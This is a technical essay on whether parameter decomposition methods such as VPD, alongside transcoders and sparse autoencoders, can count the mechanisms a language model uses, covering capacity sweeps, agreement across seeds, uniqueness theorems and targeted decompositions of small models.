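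A third possible explanation is that SPD can't split a matrix of a given size into more than a certain number of subcomponents, as one reader suggested when Bushnaq and colleagues announced SPD on the forum LessWrong. Such a limit could make the count level off in any network, whatever its mechanisms.

The rank of a matrix can't be a general limit on its number of subcomponents, because SPD found 40 in a toy matrix of rank 10. That matrix had 40 columns, so the limit might be the longer side of the matrix. In the language model, the longer sides of the six matrices in a layer add up to 9,216. Layer 0 of the main run had the most alive subcomponents, with 3,709 by the mean-importance rule, about 40% of that total. Such a limit doesn't seem to explain the overall count, though it could still affect individual matrices.

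There was also only one run at each capacity, so the difference between 6,500 and 7,000 could be a weak trend or normal variation between runs.

### Are the larger transcoders splitting latents?

The count can grow because latents split or because larger dictionaries find concepts that smaller ones missed. To distinguish the two, Bushnaq and colleagues compared the latents' output directions in transcoders of different sizes, treating a cosine similarity above 0.5 as a match. A latent in the smaller transcoder with several matches in the larger one has probably split. They did the same for VPD with the subcomponents of the matrix leading out of the MLP neurons.

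When capacity grew eightfold, 57.0% of the alive latents in the 4,000-latent PLT had more than one match in the 32,000-latent PLT, compared with 2.7% of the alive subcomponents in the smallest VPD run when matched against the largest. The transcoders in this check were trained on local activations.

The 57.0% is good evidence that transcoder latents split, but it doesn't measure how much of the growth comes from splitting. It amounts to about 2,280 latents. If each of the other 1,720 had one counterpart in the larger dictionary, those 2,280 would need about 13 descendants each to fill the rest. Some may have that many, but many of the larger dictionary's latents could also be new.

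The 2.7% is harder to interpret, because a subcomponent can't have two matches unless it has one. VPD's subcomponents match poorly even between runs that differ only in their random seed, where the average best similarity of the directions they write is 0.48, just under the threshold. Many of them may therefore have no match at all in the larger run. We would need to know how often a subcomponent with at least one match has another:

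| Share of subcomponents with any match | Share of those with more than one |
|---|---|
| 100% | 2.7% |
| 50% | 5.4% |
| 10% | 27% |
| 5% | 54% |

The last row would make VPD look about as prone to splitting as the transcoders, which is probably too pessimistic. Bushnaq and colleagues report qualitatively stable results for thresholds between 0.3 and 0.7, and at 0.3 many more subcomponents should have at least one match. But reporting the share of subcomponents with exactly one match would settle the question.

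The result of this check also depends partly on the flat count. The larger PLT had about eight times as many alive latents to match, while the two VPD runs had about the same number of alive subcomponents. Even if VPD had found an entirely different set of 7,000 subcomponents in the larger run, few would have had two matches. We would expect the low figure if VPD doesn't split mechanisms, but it adds little to the evidence from the count.

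### When a strong penalty made SPD split components

SPD once showed something like feature splitting, but the cause was the strength of the importance penalty, not capacity. Bushnaq and colleagues varied this strength, $\beta_3$, on the one-layer network with 100 functions. When it was too high, SPD divided the output matrix into roughly 100 subcomponents, about one for each function, instead of the expected 50. Many of these subcomponents also had small importances for other functions.

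In a later post, Bushnaq and colleagues traced this to the function that turns the importance predictor's raw score into an importance. SPD gave this function a slope of 0.01 for negative scores, so that they would still have a gradient, and used the result in the masks. A raw score of −40 became an importance of −0.4, and the mask could be anything from −0.4 to 1.

A negative mask subtracts a subcomponent instead of removing it. Bushnaq and colleagues originally thought this was safe, since subtracting a subcomponent that doesn't affect the output should be as harmless as adding it. In practice, subcomponents usually have some effect, especially during training. The importance penalty also used a different version of the function, which did treat all negative scores as zero.

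This let the predictor change how much a supposedly unused subcomponent contributed on average, from one input to the next, without increasing the penalty. For example, a mask drawn evenly between 0 and 1 averages 0.5, while one drawn between −0.4 and 1 averages 0.3. That amounts to using the subcomponent without counting it, and it may have helped SPD compensate for the errors of a bad split. Bushnaq and colleagues say only that negative masks made training unstable.

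When the score is negative, VPD sets the importance to exactly zero, so the mask can be anything from 0 to 1 but never negative. The function still passes back a gradient there as if the slope were 0.01, but only when this would raise the score. With this change, the spurious splitting in the toy network largely disappeared.

A capacity sweep at the right penalty strength would not have revealed the problem. Other warning signs were that the main importances fell far below 1 and reconstruction got much worse. Bushnaq and colleagues recommend checking that at least some subcomponents have an importance of 1 on most inputs, and lowering the penalty if they don't. This check is useful even with the corrected function, because a strong enough penalty can still favour a false decomposition, as in the two-dimensional example with four projections.

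### The level depends on the penalties

The VPD sweep varied capacity but not the strength of the penalties, so it shows that the count is stable for one choice of penalty strengths. With other strengths, the count would probably settle at a different level. According to Bushnaq and colleagues, too strong an importance penalty makes the decomposition collapse and reconstruct the output poorly, while too weak a penalty leaves too many subcomponents active at once. Strengthening the frequency penalty also affects the count, by increasing the overall pressure towards sparsity.

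In these runs, the count of 6,500 to 7,000 therefore does not depend on capacity, though it still depends on the trade-off between a short description and an accurate one. This is still an advantage over transcoders, whose alive count depends on a number the researcher picks before training.

Bushnaq and colleagues say they have seen the same pattern in every model they have decomposed with SPD or VPD, despite extensive searches over the settings. These models include several toy networks and a two-layer language model trained on simple stories. But they show the full sweep for only one language model, which has just four layers. A stronger test would repeat the sweep at several penalty strengths, and at each one measure the reconstruction error and run a new adversarial search. If the count stayed flat at every strength, we could plot it against the error to see how much it depends on the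 accuracy we require.

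## Checking whether repeated runs find the same components

VPD's count of alive components barely changes as capacity grows, but two runs can find the same number of components without finding the same ones. To check for this, we train a method twice, changing only the random seed that sets the starting values, and compare the components from the two runs. Components from end-to-end transcoders and VPD match noticeably less well between runs than those from transcoders trained on local activations.

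### Measuring agreement between two runs

The parts of a dictionary or decomposition come in no fixed order, so we first need to decide which ones to compare. The usual measure is the mean max cosine similarity. It compares each of the $n$ parts in run $A$ with the most similar part in run $B$, and averages the results:

$$\text{MMCS}(A,B)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_j\,\cos(a_i,b_j)$$

Suppose two runs each find three directions in a plane, run $A$ at 0, 10 and 90 degrees and run $B$ at 5, 50 and 90 degrees. The first two directions in $A$ are both 5 degrees from the same direction in $B$ (a similarity of 0.996), and the third has an exact match. The average score is 0.997, even though no direction in $A$ is close to $B$'s direction at 50 degrees. If we instead match each direction in $B$ to the closest one in $A$, the average score is 0.92.

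*Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) deals with this by averaging the two scores. We can also require one-to-one matches, which gives 0.92 here. The choice seems to matter little for real SAEs. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) found that the best one-to-one matching pairs most latents with their nearest neighbour.

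A score of 1 means perfect agreement, but unrelated runs score above 0, because the closest of several thousand random directions will resemble any given direction a little. Scores therefore need a baseline, such as the similarity between two runs before training.

### Training on the output lowers agreement

Braun and colleagues compared dictionaries trained with different seeds on layer 6 of GPT-2 small. Two local dictionaries learned similar latents, and so did two later-layer dictionaries, but two plain end-to-end dictionaries learned quite different ones. This suggests that many sets of latents can produce the same output by different paths through the later layers. Penalising errors in those layers apparently rules out many of these sets.

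Bushnaq and colleagues repeated the test in 2026 on their four-layer language model.

| Parts compared | Similarity across seeds | Before training |
|---|---|---|
| PLT latents, local | 0.81 | – |
| CLT latents, local | 0.61 | – |
| PLT latents, end-to-end | 0.44 | – |
| CLT latents, end-to-end | 0.35 | – |
| VPD, directions written ($U$) | 0.48 | 0.13 |
| VPD, directions read ($V$) | 0.52 | 0.13 |
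| VPD, whole rank-one pieces | 0.28 | 0.01 |
| VPD, grouped components | 0.32 | – |

Training on the output lowers the score by more than 40% for both kinds of transcoder. VPD's separate directions score slightly better than the end-to-end transcoders but far worse than the local PLTs.

The 0.28 for whole pieces is on a different scale. The similarity of two rank-one matrices is the product of the similarities of their two vectors:

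$$\cos\big(UV^\top,\,U'V'^\top\big)=\cos(U,U')\,\cos(V,V')$$

Two subcomponents whose read and write directions each match at 0.8 therefore match at only 0.64 as a whole. The transcoder scores presumably compare one direction per latent, as Bushnaq and colleagues did when they looked for feature splitting. If the other direction matched equally well, whole latents would score roughly 0.65 for local PLTs and 0.19 for end-to-end ones, so VPD would still fall between them. Chance agreement also depends on the vectors' number of dimensions and the number of candidates, which differ between the methods.

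The averages also don't show how agreement is distributed across subcomponents. VPD could score about 0.48 on the directions it writes because every subcomponent has a mediocre match, or because 40% have perfect matches and the rest match only as well as before training. In the second case, we could trust a substantial part of the decomposition.

### Many right answers, or too few constraints?

The methods designed to find only the parts a network uses are less repeatable in these results, which is a problem for anyone who wants to count those parts. This may be because an end-to-end loss constrains the output less. In this model, a local PLT has to reproduce 768 numbers at each position, while an end-to-end loss is low for any vector that leads to the right prediction. This lets a dictionary leave out unused information, but it also lets the results vary between runs. High agreement doesn't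 prove that a latent is used, since a local dictionary could find the same unused direction every time.

Bushnaq and colleagues doubt that a network has a single correct decomposition. They point out that neural networks are easy to train partly because so many settings of the weights solve the same problem. They suggest that a network may likewise have a space of optimal decompositions, all mechanistically faithful. They consider agreement across seeds desirable but probably less important than faithfulness.

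This analogy is incomplete, because even if many different networks could solve a task, it doesn't follow that one trained network, with its weights fixed, can be divided up in many equally good ways. The low scores could also mean that VPD's training objective doesn't constrain the parts tightly enough, or that training gets stuck before it finds the best solution. Paulo and Belrose give the last explanation for SAEs, whose loss has many local optima.

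This possibility is worth taking seriously because the main VPD run failed under longer adversarial searches. Unless other runs do much better, their disagreement isn't evidence that several fully faithful decompositions exist. Training several seeds against stronger adversaries would help settle the question. If agreement rose along with robustness, weak constraints would explain much of the present disagreement. If robust decompositions still disagreed, the idea of a space of solutions would be more convincing.

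Some disagreement is harmless, because a component of rank two or more can be split into rank-one subcomponents in many ways. Grouping the subcomponents should remove these differences, but it raises the score only from 0.28 to 0.32. Either these differences explain little of the disagreement, or the grouping is unreliable. Low agreement doesn't seem inevitable, because two seeds agreed strongly when Vigouroux and Sharkey decomposed the same model for just two prompts.

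### How repeatable are ordinary SAEs?

Agreement between local dictionaries varies widely with their design. Paulo and Belrose trained two TopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on an MLP layer of Pythia-160M, a small language model. They matched latents between the SAEs twice, once by the directions the latents read and once by the directions they write. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each match. The two SAEs shared 42% of their latents by this rule, while SAEs with 131,000 latents on the much larger Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Across nine seeds on Pythia-160M, about 35% of latents still appeared in only one run.

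Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) argue more optimistically in *Position* that researchers can achieve high consistency with suitable training, and they report an average similarity of 0.80 for TopK SAEs on language-model activations. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because one is an average and the other is a share above a cut-off. If 60% of latents matched at 0.97 and the other 40% at 0.55, the average would be 0.80, but only 60% would count as shared.

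The largest test is by Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents, and measured how often each latent reappeared in the other runs at a similarity of 0.7 or more. They also compared other kinds of SAE, including JumpReLU, which learns a separate activation threshold for each latent.

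| SAE type | L0 | Variance explained | Latents in at least 95% of other runs | Latents in at most 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with sparsity penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |

ReLU SAEs are the most repeatable but explain the least variance, so a count can be more repeatable because the dictionary explains less. Their repeatability also fits the 2024 result, since Braun and colleagues used ReLU dictionaries. In the main TopK setting, more training reduced the share of latents that almost never reappeared, but this share levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

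In these SAEs, the stable latents, those that recur across seeds, also affect the output more. Gerasimov and colleagues compared the effects of removing stable and unstable latents, taking four times as many unstable ones to allow for their lower activity. Removing the unstable latents still damaged the model's predictions much less. When they trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable latents collapsed, even though latents could still score highly on interpretability. Checking whether latents recur across seeds can therefore reveal an artefact that interpretability scores don't detect.

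Comparing repeated runs is less useful for finding units that can't be split. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained TopK SAEs with 8,192 latents on Pythia-70M, using three seeds. With 64 active latents per token, 64% of latents recurred in all three runs. With 128, 56% did. With 256, 3% did, partly because most latents in that dictionary rarely or never fired.

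Latents with close neighbours in their own dictionary recurred more often than isolated ones, the opposite of what Lim and colleagues expected. The matches seem genuine, because matched latents fired on the same tokens (a median correlation of 0.90 at the two lower settings). But close neighbours are what we would expect from feature splitting, so a latent can apparently recur in every run and still be one of several narrow versions of a broader feature.

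All three SAE runs in that study used the same data order, as did those of Paulo and Belrose. Lim and colleagues think this probably makes the runs easier to match, so agreement could be lower if the order also differed between runs.

### Counting only the parts that recur

If only some latents recur across runs, we could count just those. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders on layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, with 64 active latents per token. They counted the latents whose input and output directions both had a match above 0.7 in the other run.

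| Capacity | Recurring latents | Their share of all activations |
|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 29.6% |
| 65,000 | 13,000 | 24.9% |
| 128,000 | 16,500 | 21.6% |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 20.4% |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 13.7% |

The number of latents that recur across runs grows by about 28% with each doubling of the transcoder's capacity up to 256,000, and by only 4% per doubling after that. Local transcoders can therefore give a fairly steady count if we discard the latents that don't recur. That count is close to 20,480, which is the number of neurons in the layer if we count each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. About half of the recurring latents in the largest transcoder closely match individual neurons.

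But these 22,000 latents account for less than a seventh of the transcoder's activity, so they leave out most of what it does. Some of the other latents may be undertrained. In a transcoder with 262,000 latents, those that didn't match neurons stayed fairly close to their random starting directions, with a median similarity of 0.48. If latents start in different directions in two runs and move little, the runs will disagree whatever the network contains, so longer training or a better starting point might raise the count.

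### Can the number be fixed when the parts are not?

The number of components can be well defined even if repeated runs disagree about what the components are. For example, a plane has infinitely many bases, but each contains exactly two vectors. This theorem about vector spaces depends on the vectors in a basis being linearly independent, meaning that none is a linear combination of the others. Given two bases, we can swap the vectors of one into the other, one at a time, and still span the whole space, so neither basis can be larger than the other.

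The rank of a weight matrix is the smallest number of rank-one pieces that add up to it, but there are many ways to choose those pieces. For example, when SPD decomposed an identity matrix of rank two, the rank determined the number of subcomponents, but the choice of subcomponents was arbitrary.

An overcomplete dictionary has more directions than the space has dimensions, so the directions can't all be independent and the theorem doesn't apply. For example, a set of three directions or fifty can span a plane. The same is true of a weight matrix with more subcomponents than its rank.

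Gerasimov and colleagues built artificial data in 32 dimensions from 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. SAEs with different seeds recovered the other 80 almost perfectly, but the directions for the 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. The runs still found similar subspaces for those 20, so we could say with confidence that the plane has two dimensions, but not that it contains 20 features. They found a similar pattern in GPT-2, where the unstable latents from different runs span much the same subspace, which again establishes the number of dimensions but not the number of components.

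### What the uniqueness theorems require

Linear independence makes each vector's description in a basis unique, but an overcomplete dictionary has to rely on sparsity instead. The classical condition for uniqueness uses the dictionary's spark, the smallest number of its directions that are linearly dependent. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) explains that if the spark is greater than $2k$, no vector has two different descriptions with $k$ or fewer active directions each. If a vector had two, subtracting one from the other would leave a combination of at most $2k$ directions that adds up to zero, which is impossible when the spark is greater than $2k$.

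That settles the description once we have the dictionary. Song and colleagues adapt an older theorem to show when the dictionary itself is unique. Suppose two dictionaries of $m$ directions both satisfy the spark condition and exactly reproduce a suitable set of data with $k$ active directions per example. They must then be identical, apart from the order and scale of their directions. The theorem guarantees that a suitable set exists with this many examples:

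$$k\binom{m}{k}^2$$

For 16 directions with three active, this is 940,800 examples. For 16,384 directions with 64 active, it has more than 360 digits. Fewer examples may be enough in practice: with 50,000 examples in the small case, TopK SAEs matched the true directions with an average similarity of 0.97. But the theorem assumes that both dictionaries have the same size, so it shows only that the parts can be determined once their number is fixed. We still need to know whether anything determines that number.

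A theorem by Peng and colleagues comes closest to doing this. They assume that every activation vector is an exact sum of at most $K$ features from a set of $M$. Under their conditions, any exact dictionary must allow at least $K$ active directions per input, and one with fewer than $M$ directions in total needs at least $2K$ on some inputs. The proof resembles the one for vector spaces. It pairs each of the $M$ features with a different direction in the other dictionary, which must therefore have at least $M$ directions.

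$M$ is therefore a property of the activations. It is the smallest size of any exact dictionary that uses fewer than $2K$ directions per input. This result is weaker than the theorem about bases because it doesn't rule out dictionaries with more than $M$ directions. Its conditions are also strict. Every combination of $K$ features has to occur in the data at sufficiently varied strengths, and the reconstruction has to be exact, whereas the TopK SAEs in the GPT-2 study left 11% of the variance unexplained with 64 active latents.

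Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, prove that two SAEs of equal size must have nearly the same dictionary and activations if both reconstruct the data with little error, the data are varied enough, and directions that the SAEs use together are close to perpendicular. The remaining differences shrink to zero as the reconstruction error does.

They also prove that a stable dictionary isn't always enough, because for some dictionaries two encoders can reconstruct the data equally well while activating different latents. Their tests on Pythia-160M show how much this could matter for counting the parts used on one input. Two TopK SAEs with 4,096 latents had an average similarity of 0.81, but the sets of 40 latents they activated on the same token had only about 23 in common after matching. Allowing negative strengths raised the overlap to about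 31. The version with the lowest reconstruction error had one of the lowest overlaps, about 22. Nelson and colleagues attribute this to difficulties in training.

These theorems are about dictionaries for activations. A comparable result for VPD would have to show that its sum and ablation requirements determine the number of components even where they don't determine the components themselves. Until someone proves this, the agreement between VPD's alive counts at different capacities is only an empirical finding. A single run can at most give an upper limit on the number of components needed. If a decomposition with 7,000 components met the requirements, the smallest number that could meet them would be 7,000 or fewer.

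## Counting in larger models and for chosen behaviours

A count of used components applies only to a particular set of inputs, and it leaves out any component the network never needs on those inputs, even if that component is important on others. The count of 9,972 alive subcomponents in the four-layer language model comes from a general collection of text and code. Researchers who want to study one behaviour, or who lack the resources to decompose a whole model, have counted components on much narrower data, which makes the result depend more on which inputs they choose.

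### The same network gives different counts on different inputs

Suppose one token in a thousand of a general data set is CSS, and a subcomponent has an importance of 1 on one CSS token in 10,000 and 0 everywhere else. Its mean importance is one in 10,000 on CSS but one in ten million on the general data. With a cut-off of one in a million, the subcomponent counts as alive on CSS but dead on general text.

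The count also depends on which outputs have to stay the same. Bushnaq and colleagues looked for the subcomponents that the four-layer model needs to predict "her" after "The princess lost". They froze the finished subcomponents and trained new importances for this one prediction. Training with random and adversarial masks left 150 subcomponents, training with random masks alone left 14, and simply switching off the unneeded ones during training left 6.

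The six subcomponents explain only part of how the model predicts "her". Four carry the femaleness of "princess" forward to the next token, and two respond to the verb "lost" and make a pronoun more likely. With only these six on, the model gives "her" a probability of 0.895, compared with 0.586 in the original model, because they leave out whatever normally favours other words. When an adversary turns some of the missing subcomponents back on, the probability falls below 0.0005. The set of 14 fails in the same way, but with the set of 150 the probability stays at 0.443.

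The gap between 6 and 150 comes partly from the importance penalty, not only from the adversary. The penalty's strength was 1.0 for the small set and 0.09 for the large one, and a stronger penalty removes more subcomponents. A similar search for "his" after "The prince lost", with a penalty of 0.05, found 160 subcomponents, 95 of which also appeared at the same positions in the set of 150. The two searches used different penalties, so the gap between 150 and 160 means little.

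A component that two behaviours share may play a different role in each. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) had a language model describe the inputs on which removing a single weight changes a transformer's predictions, then checked each description on new text. In transformers with mostly zero weights, 12% to 31% of the weights had one short description that held across the training distribution. The share was lower in ordinary transformers. The study tested single weights, not rank-one subcomponents, but the result is a reason not to assume that a component's role on narrow data is its only role.

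### Why we can't just run the method on a few prompts

The obvious way to count the parts behind one behaviour is to run SPD or VPD on examples of that behaviour alone. With few examples, though, the ablation tests lose their force. Take a weight matrix $W$ that receives only five different activation vectors $x_1,\dots,x_5$, none of which is a combination of the others. We can then find five directions $v_i$ such that $v_i\cdot x_j$ is 1 when $i=j$ and 0 otherwise, and write

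$$W = \sum_{i=1}^{5} (W x_i)\,v_i^\top + \Delta$$

On input $x_j$, piece $j$ produces the whole output $Wx_j$, while the other pieces and the remainder $\Delta$ produce exactly zero. We can therefore remove any combination of the others, and each input needs only one piece. This decomposition is a lookup table, which the ablation tests are meant to exclude, yet it passes them perfectly. It also works for any $W$, so the count of five depends on the inputs, not the network. On general text, the activation vectors far outnumber the dimensions, so no such set of directions exists.

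Vigouroux and Sharkey make the same point geometrically, arguing that narrow data fill only part of activation space and leave the components arbitrary in the remaining directions. When they ran the ordinary method on two prompts, removing any subcomponent it found badly damaged the model's performance on unrelated text.

### Targeted decomposition

Their solution, targeted parameter decomposition, trains on two streams of data at once. The target data are the inputs to explain, and the other stream comes from the model's ordinary training data. Each matrix is a sum of rank-one subcomponents and a catch-all component:

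$$W' = \sum_{i=1}^{C} m_i\,U_iV_i^\top + m_\Delta\Big(W-\sum_{i=1}^{C}U_iV_i^\top\Big)$$

VPD has a remainder of this kind too, but it forces the remainder to be small. Here the catch-all can be as large as it likes and hold everything the target data don't need. A training step goes like this:

1. On a batch of target data, an adversary chooses the masks $m_i$ and $m_\Delta$. It can remove the catch-all completely, so the subcomponents have to produce the output by themselves.
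2. On an equally large batch of ordinary text, the catch-all stays fully on ($m_\Delta = 1$), and the subcomponents get random masks.
3. The importance penalty applies to both batches, and one update combines the gradients from the two.

A mechanism that the model uses only on ordinary text ends up in the catch-all, where it adds nothing to the penalty. The pieces of a lookup table would activate on many kinds of ordinary text, so they would either damage the model's output on that text under random masks or need a high importance there, which would add to the penalty.

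Vigouroux and Sharkey first tried this on toy networks. In the network with 100 functions, they targeted three inputs and recovered exactly three mechanisms in the input matrix. Training took about 500 steps instead of 2,500, and worked with as few as 5 subcomponents per matrix instead of at least 100. A second network contains an identity matrix of rank two. The method found one subcomponent for that matrix when they targeted one feature and two when they targeted three, so the count for the same matrix changed with the target data.

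### Two prompts, and a ceiling on the count

They then decomposed the four-layer model for two prompts, "import numpy as" and "import pandas as", which the model completes with "np" and "pd". The decomposition used 77 of its 1,920 available subcomponents. Runs with two random seeds gave closely matching results, especially for the directions the subcomponents read.

A decomposition for both prompts should also contain roughly the parts found for each prompt separately. Of the 77 subcomponents, 69 had a strong match in the single-prompt runs: 18 only in the run for "numpy", 19 only in the run for "pandas", and 32 in both. Because the behaviours share parts, their separate counts can't simply be added. Doing so would count the 32 shared subcomponents twice and give 101 matches instead of 69.

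These are good signs that the parts are reproducible, but the number 77 is harder to interpret. Each prompt has three tokens, and the first is always the same, so each matrix receives only five different activation vectors. By the argument above, five pieces per matrix are enough to reproduce the output, or 120 across the model's 24 matrices. The count of 77 is 64% of that ceiling.

The full decomposition of the same model uses 1,708 subcomponents on the same two prompts, about 22 times as many. Vigouroux and Sharkey attribute the difference to merging. If two subcomponents in one matrix are always active together on the target data, at constant strengths $a$ and $b$, their joint output is always $aU_1+bU_2$, a single direction that one subcomponent can produce. Text that used the two separately would distinguish them, but the target data contain none. Vigouroux and Sharkey therefore advise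 choosing target data that are varied enough to separate the components of interest but activate as few others as possible.

### A submodel for CSS

Their larger test targeted all CSS code in the Pile, with comments removed so that the count would exclude mechanisms for ordinary English. The decomposition yielded 1,638 subcomponents out of 6,584 available, with an average of 89.6 active on each token. Under adversarial masks, the KL divergence on CSS averaged 0.45.

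Vigouroux and Sharkey tested whether the 1,638 components are enough by running the model with only those components in its weight matrices. On CSS, its output stayed fairly close to the original model's, with a KL divergence of about 0.6. On every other language, the divergence was at least 2, and the model mostly predicted a single token, such as "the" for English and "count" for Python.

The counts of 1,638 subcomponents for CSS and 9,972 for the whole model come from separate decompositions with different units, so their ratio, 16%, doesn't measure the share of the model's subcomponents used on CSS, which is unknown. Merging may also have lowered the CSS count, though it should have less effect than with two prompts, because CSS is far more varied. Many of the 1,638 are also active on other text, so removing them all would damage more than the model's handling of CSS. Some are very specific,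 though, including one that responds to indentation in CSS but not in Python.

The run took about 7% of the compute of the full VPD decomposition. It trained about a sixth as many subcomponents on roughly 3.3 billion tokens, half of them CSS, compared with 13 billion tokens for the full decomposition. Its importance predictor has about 52 million weights, based on the published dimensions, which is a tenth as many as VPD's. The lower compute makes it practical to repeat a count with other seeds and capacities, but the published tests of this kind on language models cover only the two prompts and vary only the seed.

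### SPD on two sentences in GPT-2 small

An earlier attempt at a larger model lacked these safeguards. In November 2025, Christensen and Smith applied SPD to GPT-2 small using two sentences, "Kobe Bryant plays the sport of basketball" and "Tiger Woods plays the sport of golf". They decomposed several layers and replaced random subsets of these layers during training, although Bushnaq and colleagues describe the work as a decomposition of a single layer.

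The random subsets were meant to prevent what Christensen and Smith call cheating. Two sentences need only a small part of the model, so training can build new mechanisms in the unused part. They often saw the last layer keep extra subcomponents, which let the earlier layers have almost none. A few rank-one subcomponents at the end can write the right answer directly, giving a short description of a computation that GPT-2 doesn't perform. If training replaces only some layers at a time, a shortcut in one layer can't rely on matching changes in the others.

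The decomposition has 96 active subcomponents, out of 768 available per matrix. Two in the first MLP layer respond to "obe" and "Bryant", and one responds to "Woods". Removing those directions from the original weights made the model much less likely to name the right sport but had little effect on a set of 100 other facts. The model could still answer "Tiger Woods" when asked for the most famous athlete in golf.

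This suggests that the three subcomponents matter for these facts, but it is much weaker evidence for the total of 96. The experiment included no adversarial test and no stream of ordinary text, and it used only one seed and one capacity. The count also omits some of what attention does. If no query or key subcomponent is active, the layer still spreads its attention evenly over the earlier tokens, and the model may be using the resulting average.

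The count of 11 subcomponents in one matrix of the small copying transformer is also hard to interpret. The model's activations have only 16 dimensions, so no matrix has a rank above 16, and the count may reflect the model's width more than the number of mechanisms it has.

### Tying weights to activation features

Cao and colleagues reached models of up to 8 billion parameters with activation-supported parameter decomposition (ASPD), published in September 2026. Their method trains a sparse dictionary on the residual stream and a set of rank-one weight components at the same time, with one component for each latent. Let $r$ be the residual-stream vector, $x$ the input to the weight matrix and $g_c(r)$ the strength of latent $c$. A component is on exactly when its latent is active:

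$$\hat y = \sum_{c=1}^{C} \mathbb{1}[g_c(r)>0]\;u_c\,(v_c\cdot x)$$

The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Training minimises two squared errors with equal weight, each scaled by the variance of what it reconstructs. In simplified form:

$$L = \|Wx-\hat y\|_2^2 + \|r-\hat r\|_2^2$$

The first objective trains the components to reproduce the matrix's output, and the second trains the latents to reconstruct the residual stream $r$. For most matrices, $r$ comes from before the matrix, so the latent describes what the component reads. For the attention output matrix, $r$ comes from after it, so the latent describes what the component writes. The method is practical in deep networks because this training signal is local.

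In their comparison with VPD, Cao and colleagues gave the matrix from GPT-2 small 24,576 components and the matrices from Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-3-8B 36,864 each. They also decomposed all 72 matrices of GPT-2 small together, with 6,144 components per matrix and 442,368 in total. That run used 2 billion tokens and four GPUs.

The researchers set both the capacity and L0 (32 for each matrix), so none of these numbers is a finding about the model. An extra loss also revives components that die, which pushes the alive count towards the capacity. What counts as one component is debatable too. In each layer of GPT-2 small, the query, key and value matrices share one set of latents, and the other three matrices share another. Components that share a latent always switch on together, and counting each such group as one reduces the total from 442,368 to 147,456.

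Cao and colleagues compare ASPD with VPD on interpretability, editing and how much the components overlap, but not on reconstruction error or alive counts. Overlap matters for counting because components that fire on the same tokens may be pieces of one mechanism. On a scale from 0 (no tokens in common) to 1 (the same tokens), pairs of VPD components averaged 0.44 on Gemma and 0.18 on Qwen, against 0.03 for ASPD on both. Cao and colleagues also found that VPD's sparsity penalty was often too weak or too strong. In some variants they adjusted it automatically to keep L0 near 32, which makes VPD's L0 a chosen setting again.

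### Does this bring back the old problem?

A dictionary of the residual stream needs latents for everything the stream contains, including information that a given matrix ignores, and ASPD attaches a weight component to every latent. Cao and colleagues assume that a component tied to unused information will have small weights. If so, an active component isn't necessarily a used one, and a count would need a further cut-off for size or, better, a test of each component's effect on the output. Reproducing the matrix's output doesn't solve this problem, because later layers may not use all of that output.

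They had tried the more obvious design, in which the latents depend on the matrix's own input, but most components inside attention and MLP layers became nearly dead. They suggest this happened because these layers process only a little of the information in the residual stream. If so, the small number of working components was evidence of how much the matrix uses, and the richer input hides that evidence. The small number could also have resulted from a failure of training.

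There are also signs of feature splitting. A study of how GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" found many components for tokens that follow a name, but only a few of those components mattered. The study gives splitting as one possible cause and suggests that using more components per matrix might reveal finer ones. It also acknowledges that VPD's ablation loss, which ASPD leaves out, should prevent splitting by design.

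### From 67 million parameters to larger models

| Method | Model | Inputs | Capacity | In use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VPD | 4 layers, 28 million weights | General text | 38,912 | 9,972 |
| Targeted | The same | CSS | 6,584 | 1,638 |
| Targeted | The same | Two prompts | 1,920 | 77 |
| Targeted | 12 layers, 85 million weights | Two prompts | 5,760 | 248 |
| SPD | GPT-2 small, in part | Two sentences | 768 per matrix | 96 |
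| ASPD | GPT-2 small, 72 matrices | General text | 442,368 | Not reported |

The weights in the table exclude embeddings. Only the first row combines a whole model, general text and ablation tests. The rows below it differ from it in data, method or unit, so we can't use them to estimate how the figure of 9,972 would grow in a larger network.

The two Python prompts offer the closest comparison across model sizes. Vigouroux and Sharkey found 77 subcomponents in the four-layer model and 248 in the twelve-layer model, 3.2 times as many with about three times the weights. But with a limit of five subcomponents per matrix, the maximum total also triples, from 120 to 360, so we would expect about this much growth even if the larger model solved the task in much the same way.

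The parts found in the larger model seem real. Removing the ones specific to a prompt erased its completion and left the model's predictions on other text almost unchanged, with a KL divergence below 0.01. When the researchers swapped the directions written by two pairs of subcomponents, the model completed "numpy" with "pd" and "pandas" with "np". Training had not optimised for such swaps, so this is better evidence of faithfulness than another ablation. However, the test used a short memorised phrase, which is an easy case, and the researchers tried only two pairs.

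The main obstacle to a full count is the amount of computation it requires. VPD's subcomponents for the four-layer model contain about 121 million weights and its importance predictor about 540 million, together about 23 times the 28 million weights being decomposed. At that ratio, a model with 8 billion parameters would need well over 100 billion trainable weights, though nobody knows whether the predictor has to grow that fast. Longer texts add to the computation. In Christensen and Smith's small copying model, using a predictor that could read the rest of the text reduced the speed from 12 steps per second to 10 on texts of 16 tokens, and from 9 to 6 on texts of 1,024, even with an optimised form of attention.

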